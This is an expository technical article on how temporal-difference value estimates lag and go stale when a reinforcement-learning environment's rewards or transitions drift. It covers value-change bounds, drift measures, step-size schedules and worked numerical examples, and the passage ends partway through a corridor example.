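# Value estimation in drifting environments: how temporal-difference learning goes out of date

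## Value functions, temporal-difference learning and changing environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Much of it involves prediction, because an agent needs to estimate how much reward will follow from its current situation in order to choose well. Temporal-difference (TD) learning builds such estimates from experience, one step at a time. Most of the theory behind it assumes that the rules producing the experience stay the same, but in many applications they change. Traffic shifts, users' tastes change, or a robot's motor weakens, and an estimate that was right last month no longer fits the environment.

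### States, values and the Bellman equation

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a position on a board or the joint angles of a robot. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it may involve chance.

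Value estimation takes the policy as given. Averaging over the policy's choices then removes the actions from the picture. What remains is an average reward R(s) for each state s and a probability P(s′|s) of moving from s to s′. The value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onwards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of one received now. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. The symbol κ stands for 1−γ, which appears often below.

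Now split off the first reward from the sum. Everything after it is again a discounted sum of future rewards, started one step later from s′ and multiplied by γ. Hence

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. There is one such equation per state, and with bounded rewards the system has exactly one solution. The reason is that the right-hand side pulls guesses together: if two guesses at V differ by at most c in every state, the right-hand sides they produce differ by at most γc. Applying it again and again squeezes every starting guess towards the same answer.

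The simplest example is an environment with a single state, to which the agent always returns, a mean reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. If the mean reward falls to 0.8, the equation becomes V = 0.8 + 0.9V and the correct value is 8. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, uses the general form of this process, with discount factor 1−κ and a mean reward equal to κ times the value, to work out how well any method could follow a changing value. Individual rewards vary around their mean, and the unknown value appears on both sides of the equation. These two features also cause most of the difficulty in larger problems.

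### TD(0) and bootstrapping

An agent seldom knows R or P. It has only transitions: it was in s, received r, and landed in s′. But the quantity r + γV(s′), computed from one such transition, is a random sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and its average over many visits to s is exactly that right-hand side. So the agent can treat it as a target and move its estimate a fraction η of the way there:

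V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is the TD error, η is the step size, and the full rule is called TD(0). When V solves the Bellman equation, the TD errors average zero in every state, so the average update is also zero. In the one-state example the update is V ← V + η(r − 0.1V). While the mean reward is 1, the average update is zero at V = 10. After the mean reward falls to 0.8, the TD errors at V = 10 average −0.2, and the estimate moves down towards 8.

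Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave this family of methods its first formal treatment, although Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the idea in 1959. Sutton's illustration is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits for Saturday and then corrects Monday's forecast against what happened. A TD learner raises its predictions for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in. (The zero in TD(0) means that only the prediction for the most recent state changes; relatives of the method, known as TD(λ), also adjust earlier ones.)

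The target r + γV(s′) includes V(s′), which is itself an estimate, so TD learning updates one estimate towards another. This is called bootstrapping. Sutton defends it with an example from a board game. A player has learned from many games that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player then reaches a new position that leads to the bad one, but wins by luck. A method that learns only from final outcomes would associate the new position fully with winning. TD learning would rate it as bad, which is more sensible because that rating draws on all the earlier games.

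That defence assumes that the earlier games are still relevant. Suppose a weaker opponent has taken over, and the player now wins half the time from the "bad" position. The stored 10% is wrong, and bootstrapping passes the error on to the new position, which the player has reached only against the new opponent. When the environment drifts, a state's estimate can therefore be out of date even if every reward and transition observed from that state is recent.

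### Linear TD and its fixed point

A table with one entry per state is impractical when there are millions of states. Linear TD describes each state by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s), and learns a list of weights θ. The estimated value is the weighted sum φ(s)ᵀθ. The update is the same as before, except that the TD error now adjusts the weights in proportion to the features of the state just left:

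θ ← θ + η [ r + γφ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ ] φ(s)

A table is the special case in which every state has a feature of its own.

To see where this rule is heading, average the update over the states in the proportions in which the policy visits them in the long run. The result is b − Aθ, where

b = E[ r φ(s) ] and A = E[ φ(s) (φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ ].

(Srikant and Ying (2019), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning*, use the opposite sign for A.) The average update is zero where Aθ = b. If no feature is redundant, exactly one list of weights, the fixed point θ*, satisfies this equation. In the one-state example, with a single feature equal to 1, A is 0.1 and b is the mean reward, so θ* is 10 before the change and 8 after it. A change in rewards changes only b. A change in transition probabilities can change both A and b, since it affects where the agent goes next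 and how often it visits each state.

The fixed point can differ from the true values. Suppose there are two states, one with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 0, and a fair coin picks the next state at every step. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 11 and 9. If the only feature is a constant 1, linear TD must assign both states the same value. Here A = 0.1 and b = 1, so it converges to 10, and more data does not reduce the error of 1 in each state.

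Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to a linear estimate generally produces a function that the features cannot express. Projection replaces it with the nearest function they can express, with squared errors weighted by how often the agent visits each state. At θ*, these two steps return the same estimate. That estimate can differ from the projection of the true value function, which is the best linear fit, although the two coincide in the example just given. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, give the standard result that the root-mean-square error at θ* is at most 1/√(1−γ²) times that of the best linear fit, or about 2.3 times for γ = 0.9.

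This approximation error exists even in a constant environment, and newer data will not remove it. Tracking error is the distance between the learner's estimate and the current fixed point, so it does not include approximation error.

### What counts as environment drift

Environment drift is a change over time in the transition probabilities P or the reward function R. Formally, a sequence (P₁, R₁), (P₂, R₂), … replaces the single pair (P, R), as in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025). The sequence must be limited in some way. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, points out that an environment free to change arbitrarily offers no consistent signal to learn from. Most of the literature studies one of three patterns of drift.

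- **One lasting change.** The rewards and probabilities hold up to some moment and different ones hold afterwards. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) chains several such switches together, with a new pair (P, R) taking over at each switching time.
- **Gradual movement.** The usual condition is that rewards and probabilities at two moments differ by less than a constant times the time between them.
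- **Recurring change.** Old conditions return. The review's example is a taxi that meets a morning rush hour, a quiet lunchtime and an evening rush hour, day after day.

An environment can follow more than one of these patterns at once. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), a variable that the agent cannot observe follows a process such as a noisy sine wave, so the environment changes slowly and also returns to how it was before. Changes of the same size can also follow different patterns. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) simulates robots whose motors permanently lose half their strength in one condition and alternate between full and half strength every 20,000 frames in another. Data collected at full strength becomes accurate again only in the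 second condition.

Drift also varies in how visible it is, which Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, treat separately from what changes and how. Sometimes a signal indicates that conditions have changed, but TD(0) as written above has no input for such a signal. It receives only rewards and next states, and a reward of 0.3 where the mean used to be 1 may be the first sign of a change or just random variation.

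The value function also moves when the agent's own policy changes. Khodadadian notes that a learner evaluating an improving policy has to keep up with it even in a fixed environment. Whether the policy or the environment changed makes little difference to the mathematics of following a moving target, but it matters a lot for stored data. If only the policy has changed, an old record of state, action, reward and next state is still a true sample of what that action does. The old policy chose its actions in different proportions, and the agent can correct for that by weighting each record by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the action to the old policy's. If the environment has changed, the equivalent correction would require the old and new transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

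Hidden state is harder to separate from drift. If a machine pays more when warm than when cold and the agent cannot see the temperature, rewards arrive in good and bad runs even though no rule has changed. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows that any environment with drifting rewards or transitions becomes a fixed one if time is added to the state as an unobserved variable, and that any fixed environment with hidden state can appear to drift. The distinction therefore depends partly on how the environment is described, and time scale is probably the best guide to which description to use. If the machine warms and cools many times within the stretch of experience that the estimate reflects, the temperature acts as extra noise around a constant average, which is worth learning. If each warm or cold period lasts long enough for the estimate to follow it, recurring drift is the more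 useful description.

### Stale transitions, lag and noise error

A stale transition is a recorded state, reward and next state produced by rewards or probabilities that no longer hold. Yang and colleagues label each transition with the regime in force when the agent collected it, and count it as stale whenever the present regime is a different one. A stale transition may not be identifiable from its contents alone. In the one-state example, a single reward of 0.9 could easily have come from before or after the change. A stale transition also becomes accurate again when its regime returns, so age does not determine staleness.

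Tracking error has two continuing sources, and a thought experiment separates them. Run a thousand copies of the same learner through the same history of drift, all starting at the correct value, but give each copy its own random rewards and transitions. Some time after the mean reward has dropped to 0.8, the copies might average 8.6, with individual estimates scattered between 8.2 and 9.0. The gap of 0.6 between their average and the current fixed point is the lag. It comes from the movement of the fixed point, has the same sign in a typical copy, and acts as a bias. The scatter around 8.6 is the noise error. It comes from random samples and acts as a variance. A real learner is one copy, so it sees neither part separately. (A poor initial guess adds a third part, which fades as learning goes on.)

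### What convergence theorems guarantee

The classic result for linear TD in a fixed environment is a 1997 theorem by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, which Bhandari and colleagues review. The theorem requires that the data come from the policy under evaluation, that visits to states settle into stable long-run proportions, and that no feature be redundant. The step sizes must also shrink over time. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimate can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. Under these conditions, the weights converge to θ* with probability 1. With a constant step size, they approach θ* and keep fluctuating around it, and finite-time bounds quantify the size of these fluctuations.

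When the environment drifts, the current rewards and probabilities still define an A, a b and a fixed point at each moment. Once state visits have settled into their new proportions, the averaged update still has a component pointing towards that fixed point. However, the error is no longer guaranteed to vanish as data accumulate, because there is no longer a single θ* to converge to.

The shrinking step sizes that the theorem requires do harm when the environment changes. Suppose the one-state learner uses step size 1/t at update t, and the mean reward drops after 1,000 updates, when the estimate has reached 10. Each later update removes a fraction 0.1/t of the remaining gap between the estimate and the new true value, so halving the gap takes about a million further updates. With steps of 10/t, it would take only another 1,000, but if the drop came after a million stable updates, it would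 take another million. With any schedule of this kind, the learner recovers more slowly the longer the environment has been stable.

A constant step size lets the learner keep adapting indefinitely, but the noise in its estimates never dies out. The natural measure of its performance is how large the tracking error remains while the target keeps moving, so Khodadadian bounds the expected squared tracking error summed over the whole run.

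## How far the correct values move when the environment changes

A value adds up rewards over many steps, so a small change at every step accumulates. With γ = 0.99, the weights on future rewards sum to 100, so a loss of 0.01 per step lowers the value by 1. A change in transition probabilities can do more harm, because one altered step may leave the agent somewhere worse for all the steps that follow. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves limits on both effects. Its theorems concern the optimal value function (the values under the best possible policy), but the paper also states that the same limits hold for any fixed policy. The limits are easier to derive for a fixed policy.

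### Changes in rewards and in transition probabilities

Suppose that only the rewards change, from R₁ to R₂, and that no state's average reward changes by more than δ. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V₁(s) − V₂(s) = R₁(s) − R₂(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) [V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)].

Let D be the largest absolute difference between V₁ and V₂ in any state. The reward difference is at most δ, and the discounted average of value differences is at most γD. Hence D ≤ δ + γD, or

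D ≤ δ/(1−γ).

This bound measures changes in both rewards and values with the supremum norm, which is the largest absolute change in any single state. The multiplier cannot be made smaller. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, a drop of 0.2 in the mean reward lowered the value by exactly 2, the most the bound allows.

Now keep the rewards and change the transition probabilities from P₁ to P₂. The difference splits into two parts:

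V₁(s) − V₂(s) = γ Σ [P₁(s′|s) − P₂(s′|s)] V₁(s′) + γ Σ P₂(s′|s) [V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)].

The second part is again at most γD. For the first, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, and let ε be the largest such total for any starting state. Moving 1% of probability from one next state to another gives ε = 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01. If Rmax is the largest absolute reward, no value exceeds Rmax/(1−γ) in size, so the first part is at most γεRmax/(1−γ). Solving for D as before gives

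D ≤ γεRmax/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much a single misdirected transition can reduce the return, and the other reflects how many steps there are at which one could occur. Csáji and Monostori use the largest total change in transition probabilities for any state-action pair, and averaging over a policy's choices cannot increase it. An earlier bound used the largest change in any single probability, multiplied by the number of states n. If an action that always led to one state now always leads to another, the earlier bound is n/2 times as large as theirs. When rewards and transitions both change, the two limits add.

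These are worst cases. The first part of the split is zero if the old and new destinations have equal value, however much probability moves between them. For example, if every reward is zero, changing the transitions leaves the correct values the same.

### A one per cent risk of falling

With γ = 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and always returns to itself has a value of 100. Suppose the environment changes so that each step has a 1% chance of leading to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no reward. The Bellman equation becomes V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 V, so V = 1/0.0199, or about 50.25. Moving 1% of the transition probability therefore roughly halves the state's value.

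Here ε is 0.02, and the transition bound allows a change of 0.99 × 0.02/0.01² = 198. With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 100, so no change can exceed 100 and the bound is correct but vacuous. In general, with rewards between 0 and Rmax, the bound covers the full range of possible values once γε reaches 1−γ. For γ = 0.99, that happens when about half a per cent of the probability has moved.

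Part of the slack comes from the sign of the rewards. Csáji and Monostori allow negative as well as positive ones, which doubles the range of possible values. The simulation lemma, a standard result on evaluating a policy in an inaccurate model of the environment, takes rewards between 0 and 1 and gives half their figure, 99. That is still nearly double the actual fall. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the remaining excess to the step from one moment to the next. The usual proof adds a fresh loss at every step, as if an agent that had already fallen could fall again. They instead follow the overlap, the probability that the old and new environments still place on the same states. After t steps it is at least (1−ε/2)ᵗ, and it can never drop below zero. For rewards between 0 and 1 their result is

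D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−δ)/(1−γ(1−ε/2)).

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 49.75, exactly the fall in the example. Lobel and Parr use the same construction, a rewarding state that can move to one with zero value, to prove that no tighter bound exists in terms of γ, δ and ε alone.

| Chance of falling, per step | Actual fall in value | Simulation lemma | γεRmax/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
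| 0.1% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 99 | 198 |
| 10% | 90.8 | 990 | 1,980 |

The simulation lemma is almost exact for very small changes, so the factor of 1/(1−γ)² is inherent to the problem. The older bounds become loose as the change grows, because they increase linearly while the actual loss levels off. They therefore suit a single step of slow drift much better than the total displacement after many steps.

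Csáji and Monostori also compared the two kinds of change by running SARSA, a TD method that estimates the values of actions while improving its policy, in randomly generated grid worlds with varying costs and transitions. They used 1,000 worlds for each combination of change sizes and ran 10,000 episodes in each world. SARSA tolerated even large perturbations of the costs, but large variations in the transitions made its performance much worse. The experiment measured the agent's costs, so it is only indirect evidence about errors in value. But the results agree with the bounds, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast from the simulation lemma.

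### Changes in the discount factor

The risk of falling has the same effect on the paying state as a lower discount factor. The product 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 simply takes the place of γ in its Bellman equation. For two discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, Csáji and Monostori prove

D ≤ |γ₁−γ₂| Rmax / ((1−γ₁)(1−γ₂)).

Putting in 0.99 and 0.9801 gives 49.75 again. Changing the discount factor is not environment drift, because the designer usually chooses it. But the formula shows why values with a long horizon are so sensitive to small changes. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.505 moves the value of a state that gives a reward of 1 per step from 2 to about 2.02. Raising it by the same amount from 0.99 to 0.995 moves the value from 100 to 200. When γ is fixed and the rewards and transitions change, the values move by at most a constant times the size of the change (a property called Lipschitz continuity). No single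 constant works for all discount factors below 1, but one exists if they stay below a fixed ceiling, such as 0.99.

Changing the discount factor is also equivalent to changing the rewards. In the example, keeping γ at 0.99 and raising the reward from 1 to 2 also gives a value of 200. An analysis that covers changing rewards therefore also covers changing discount factors.

### The work of recomputing values

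Even with a limit on how far values can move, the new values must still be computed, and a change at one state can affect every state from which the agent might reach it. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how much computation it takes to keep a value estimate current as the environment changes. Their environments have S states, A actions and runs of H steps, with no discounting. Each update changes a single state-action pair, in the simplest case by moving probability from one next state to another. After every update, an algorithm must approximate the optimal value of the starting state.

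The answer depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about logical formulas. The conjecture is roughly that, as a formula's clauses get longer, no method of deciding whether it can be satisfied does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments of true and false to its n variables. If this is true, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, an average of close to S × A × H time per update, or formally (SAH)^(1−o(1)). The limit applies even to rough estimates, because a faster algorithm could not distinguish a sequence in which the optimal value reaches H/4 at some point from one in which it never exceeds H/100.

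The proof starts from the problem of deciding, given two collections of n sets, whether any set in the first contains a set from the second. Under the conjecture, even solving this approximately takes about n² time. Papadimitriou and Peng build an environment in which certain actions represent sets in the first collection, and each of these actions leads to a random element of its set. The updates then go through the second collection, changing the environment so that only elements of the current set lead to reward. The optimal value becomes high when one of the actions represents a set that contains the current one. A fast enough method for updating the value would therefore solve the set problem in less than about n² time, contradicting the conjecture.

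Updating the values is much easier when the change is a new action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping the value accurate to within a takes an average of H⁵/a³ time per addition, regardless of the number of states. A new action can only raise the optimal values, so the algorithm can leave a stored value alone until the optimal value has risen noticeably, which can happen only a limited number of times. This advantage disappears if the values must be nearly exact, because keeping the error to the order of 1/T over T additions takes nearly T time per addition.

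Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting from scratch may be better than repairing an old solution. Applying that advice to TD learning would need further argument, because their theorem concerns the worst-case computation of optimal values by an algorithm with direct access to the changed probabilities. The theorem does not cover sampling error in TD or function approximation, which includes linear TD, though they conjecture that a similar result holds for function approximation.

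### A fixed point that moves while the values stand still

The fixed point of linear TD can move even when no true value changes, because it depends on how often each state is visited, and these frequencies change with the transition probabilities.

The fixed point can move even when the true values stay the same. Suppose two states have rewards 0 and 1, and γ = 0. Only the immediate reward counts, so the true values are 0 and 1 whatever the transitions. Both states share one constant feature, so they must receive the same estimate. The fixed point is then the average reward per step, which equals the share of visits that go to the second state. If a fair coin picks the next state, the fixed point is 0.5. If the coin becomes biased and picks the first state 90% of the time, the fixed point drops to 0.1, and a learner that had settled at 0.5 has a tracking error of 0.4.

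Moving the estimate to 0.1 reduces the mean squared error under the new visit frequencies from 0.25 to 0.09, but it increases the error in the second state from 0.5 to 0.9. A designer who cares about that rarely visited state may prefer the old estimate.

Small changes in behaviour can greatly change how often an agent visits each state. Hallak and Mannor (2017), in *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a chain of 100 states in which the agent steps left or right and every state in the right half gives a reward of 1. Lowering the probability of stepping right from 0.51 to 0.49 cuts the time the agent spends in the right half from about 88% to about 12%. They evaluate the 0.51 policy with γ = 0.99, and its true values run from 0.21 at the left end to 99.97 at the right, whichever policy generates the visits. With a single constant feature, however, the fixed point is 88.08 if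 the states are weighted by the 0.51 policy's visits and 11.92 if they are weighted by the 0.49 policy's.

In this example the policy changes how often each state is visited, but a change of wind along the chain could shift the visits just as far. With γ = 0, the true values would again stay at 0 and 1, while the fixed point would move from about 0.88 to about 0.12. With a larger γ, the wind would usually change the true values too, and the fixed point would move because both the visits and the true values had changed.

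Hallak and Mannor also bound the error caused by wrong state weights. If every state's weight is correct to within some fraction, the error in the learned weights is at most that fraction times a constant. The constant depends on the rewards, the features and the inverse of the matrix A from the fixed-point equation Aθ = b. It can be large when the features are nearly redundant, because A is then close to having no inverse.

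The effect disappears if the features can express the true values exactly, because every choice of state weights that determines a unique answer then gives the same one. A table with one entry per state always meets this condition, provided the agent keeps visiting every state. The movement caused by changes in visit frequencies is therefore a side effect of approximation, and the bounds on true values earlier in this section do not cover it.

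### Measuring drift over a whole history

Proving a theorem about learning under drift requires some measure of how much the environment changes over a period. The simplest is the number of changes, which counts the steps at which the rewards or transition probabilities differ from those one step earlier. It suits an environment with rare, abrupt switches. Under gradual drift, every step counts as a change, however slight, so the number is a poor measure of how much the environment has changed.

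The variation budget takes size into account. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines one sum for rewards and one for transitions, comparing successive episodes. Written for successive time steps t, the two sums are

B_r = Σₜ max |rₜ(s,a) − rₜ₊₁(s,a)|

B_P = Σₜ max Σ |Pₜ(s′|s,a) − Pₜ₊₁(s′|s,a)|,

where each maximum runs over all states and actions and the inner sum over next states. An upper limit on these sums is the budget. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) names as its main advantage that it covers both slow and abrupt change, and recent work such as *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses it. The sums use the same norms as the bounds of Csáji and Monostori. Adding those bounds over time shows that the total distance travelled by the value function is at most B_r/(1−γ)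 + γRmaxB_P/(1−γ)².

A budget for changes in rewards and transition probabilities can still be a poor guide to how far values move. With γ = 0.99, lowering the rewarding state's reward by 0.02 lowers its value by 2. A total change of 0.02 in its transition probabilities, from introducing the 1% risk of falling, lowers its value by almost 50.

Squared variation measures how much the fixed point moves, as the sum of ‖θ*ₜ₊₁ − θ*ₜ‖² over time, where θ*ₜ is the fixed point at step t. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) bounds the tracking error of noise-free update rules, and Khodadadian builds on that work to treat noisy updates, using squared variation to measure drift. For a table of values, Khodadadian also shows that squared variation is at most 2/(1−γ)² times the summed squared changes in rewards, plus 2γ²Rmax²/(1−γ)⁴ times the summed squared changes in transitions.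 These multipliers are the earlier ones squared and doubled, but the norms differ because these weight states by visit frequency. The result requires all the transition matrices to have the same long-run visit frequencies, which excludes cases like the biased coin. For the coin, B_r is 0, B_P is 0.8 and the true values do not move, but the squared variation of the linear fixed point is 0.16.

The remaining measure limits how far the environment can be from a fixed base environment, instead of adding up its changes. Csáji and Monostori consider environments that keep changing but eventually stay within ε of the base environment's transitions and δ of its rewards. The changes represent influences that a model leaves out, such as worker fatigue or the quality of materials in a factory. The correct values in such an environment eventually stay within γεRmax/(1−γ)² + δ/(1−γ) of the base values,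 where Rmax is the largest reward in the base environment. This is enough to prove that several learning methods end up in a neighbourhood of the base values. The changes may go on forever, which would exhaust any finite variation budget, but the definition excludes a steady drift away from every base environment.

The one-state example with γ = 0.9 shows how differently these measures can rank the same three histories. In the first, the mean reward falls from 1 to 0.8 in one jump, and the correct value falls from 10 to 8. In the second, the same fall happens in 100 equal steps. In the third, the mean reward jumps between 1 and 0.8 a hundred times.

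| Measure | One jump | 100 small steps | 100 jumps back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Summed reward changes, B_r | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Squared variation of the value | 4 | 0.04 | 400 |
| Largest distance from a base reward of 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row gives the distance throughout each history, but the definition depends only on the long run. If the environment changes once and stays changed, the final conditions can therefore serve as the base, and the eventual distance is zero.

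Dividing a displacement into n equal steps leaves the variation budget unchanged but divides the squared variation by n. Squared variation is more informative for a learner that updates continually, because such a learner can keep its error smaller when the value moves gradually. Just after a single jump of 2, a previously correct estimate is wrong by 2. If the value moves in 100 steps of 0.02 instead, the learner can correct part of the error between steps.

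## How temporal-difference learning forgets, and why it lags

The faster a TD learner forgets old rewards, the more of the error from one change it corrects before the next change arrives. In the one-state example, the rate of forgetting has an exact formula.

### The weight of past rewards

The one-state update V ← V + η(r − κV) is the same as

V ← (1−ηκ)V + ηr.

Each update shrinks the old estimate a little and adds a fraction of the newest reward. After n updates from a starting estimate V₀,

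Vₙ = (1−ηκ)ⁿV₀ + η[rₙ + (1−ηκ)rₙ₋₁ + (1−ηκ)²rₙ₋₂ + … + (1−ηκ)ⁿ⁻¹r₁].

A reward that arrived k updates ago therefore has weight η(1−ηκ)ᵏ. Over a long history the weights sum to 1/κ, so a steady reward of 1 gives the correct value of 10 when γ = 0.9. Dividing this sum by η, the weight of the newest reward, gives the effective memory, 1/(ηκ), which is 100 updates for η = 0.1. A running average of the rewards, A ← A + η(r − A), has weights that shrink by a factor of 1−η per update, so its memory is 1/η, or 10 updates.

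After the correct value falls from 10 to 8, the estimate n updates later is 8 + 2 × 0.99ⁿ on average. The error halves after about 69 updates and falls to a tenth of its initial size after about 229. The running average halves its error in about 7 updates. With γ = 0.99 and the same step size, TD takes about 693 updates to halve its error.

TD is slower because its target contains the estimate. If the estimate is 2 too high, the target r + 0.9V is 1.8 too high, so the TD error reflects only 0.2 of the mistake. Even a step size of 1, which replaces the estimate with the target, leaves a memory of 1/κ = 10 updates. In the one-state case, a step size of 10 would erase the past, but the estimate would then depend on a single reward. With more states, steps that large can make the estimates diverge. For example, if two states always lead to each other, any step size above 2/(1+γ) makes the difference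 between their estimates oscillate with growing amplitude.

The long memory mostly affects errors that all states share. In the earlier example, two states have rewards 2 and 0, a fair coin picks the next state, and the values are 11 and 9. The learner now updates both estimates at every step. If both rewards fall by 0.2, both values fall by 2, and the error again takes 69 updates to halve. If the two rewards swap, the values become 9 and 11. Both targets bootstrap from the average of the two estimates, which is still correct at 10, so the error halves in 7 updates. Devraj and Meyn (2020), in *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance*, use the same distinction in a fixed environment. They study Q-learning, a TD method that learns the values of actions under the best policy, and attribute its slowness at high discount factors to one large constant that all the values share. Choosing an action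 requires only the differences between values, so their variant ignores errors in that constant.

### Lag under steady drift

Now let the correct value move by v at every update, always in the same direction. Each update removes a fraction ηκ of the average gap between the estimate and the correct value, and the drift adds v. The gap stops growing when the two balance, so the steady lag is

v/(ηκ).

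The gap between the average estimate and the correct value equals the correct value's movement per step times the effective memory. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the average estimate equals the value that was correct 100 updates ago, so it is too high while conditions get worse and too low while they improve.

If the fall from 10 to 8 happens in 100 steps of 0.02, the lag reaches about 1.27 by the time the drift ends. It would have levelled off at 2 if the drift had continued at that rate. If the same fall takes 1,000 steps of 0.002, the lag levels off at 0.2.

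When the mean reward changes by δ per step, the value changes by δ/κ per step, so the lag is δ/(ηκ²). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the lag 100 times as large, although the values themselves become only ten times as large. When transition probabilities change by ε per step, the worst-case bound on the value's movement gives a lag of up to γεRmax/(ηκ³).

Khodadadian's bound on the summed squared tracking error has a matching term for movement, equal to the squared variation divided by η²κ². Under steady drift, the squared variation grows by v² per step, so this term grows by v²/(η²κ²) per step, exactly the square of the steady lag. The bound applies to tables of values, provided the learner can sample a transition from every state at every step.

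A learner can lag even when its updates contain no noise. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that applies the exact, current Bellman update once per time step while the environment keeps changing. Setting η = 1 in the formula gives this learner a lag of up to v/κ, which is ten steps' worth of movement when γ = 0.9.

For linear TD, the matrix A from the fixed-point equation replaces κ. If the averaged update is accurate and the fixed point moves by a constant vector v at each step, the steady lag is (ηA)⁻¹v. The lag is greatest for combinations of weights that the updates rarely correct. When values are stored in a table, a state that receives 1% of the visits also receives 1% of the updates, so its estimate has a far longer memory, measured in time steps, than that of a frequently visited state.

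### Why shrinking steps fail

With step size 1/n, an error present after m updates is multiplied by about (m/n)^κ by update n, so it halves when n reaches about m × 2^(1/κ). For γ = 0.9, the multiplier 2^(1/κ) is 1,024, which is why the one-state learner needed about a million updates after a change at update 1,000. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The learner also gives its earliest rewards the most weight, which is worse than forgetting slowly because the most recent rewards should count most. The weight on reward number i is roughly proportional to i^(κ−1), which falls as i grows. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts about 63 times as much as the thousandth.

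The same arithmetic slows learning in a fixed environment, where a poor initial guess acts like outdated knowledge. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with 1/t steps the convergence time of Q-learning grows exponentially in 1/(1−γ), and gave a simple example where this is unavoidable. Devraj and Meyn found that when γ is above one half, its mean squared error can fall as slowly as 1/n^(2(1−γ)), the square of the factor above.

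For a fixed environment there are good remedies, but they do not carry over to a changing one:

- **Rescaled steps.** *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) uses steps of 1/(1+(1−γ)k) at update k, which removes the exponential cost. In the one-state example they soon approach the 10/t steps considered earlier, which weight all past rewards about equally, however old they are.
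- **Slower shrinking.** Even-Dar and Mansour show that steps of 1/t^ω, with ω between ½ and 1, also avoid the exponential cost. With ω = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, an error that appears after 1,000 updates halves in about 500 more, but one that appears after a million takes about 28,000.
- **A straight line to zero.** *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) analyses steps that decline linearly and reach zero at a planned end, and proves that the starting point fades exponentially fast. A late change fares badly. In a run of 10,000 updates that starts at η = 0.1, a change with 1,000 updates to go leaves about 61% of its error uncorrected at the end.

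With a shrinking step size η, the steady lag v/(ηκ) vanishes only if the drift v dies away faster than η does. If the drift continues at a constant rate, the lag grows without limit. A constant step size keeps the lag bounded, and how large it should be depends on the noise.

### How staleness spreads through bootstrapping

In a simple example, an agent always walks through a corridor of states from one end to the other. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving the last state and no reward anywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the last state is worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and so on. Then the final reward drops to 0, which makes every correct value 0.

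On the first walk after the change, only the last state has a nonzero TD error. The state before it still leads to the same place and still gives no reward, and the agent updates that state's estimate before reaching the exit. The target for that update is 0.9 times the last state's old estimate, so the TD error is zero. That state's estimate starts to change on the second walk, the estimate for the state before it starts to change on the third, and so on back along the corridor.

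The delay can be calculated exactly for a table with a constant step size. Imagine a coin that lands heads with probability η. The fraction of the error left after m walks in the dth state from the end equals the probability that m tosses give fewer than d heads. For η = 0.1:

| Position from the end | Walks until half the error is gone | Error left after 50 walks |
|---|---|---|
| Last state | 7 | 0.5% |
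| Fifth | 47 | 43% |
| Tenth | 97 | 98% |

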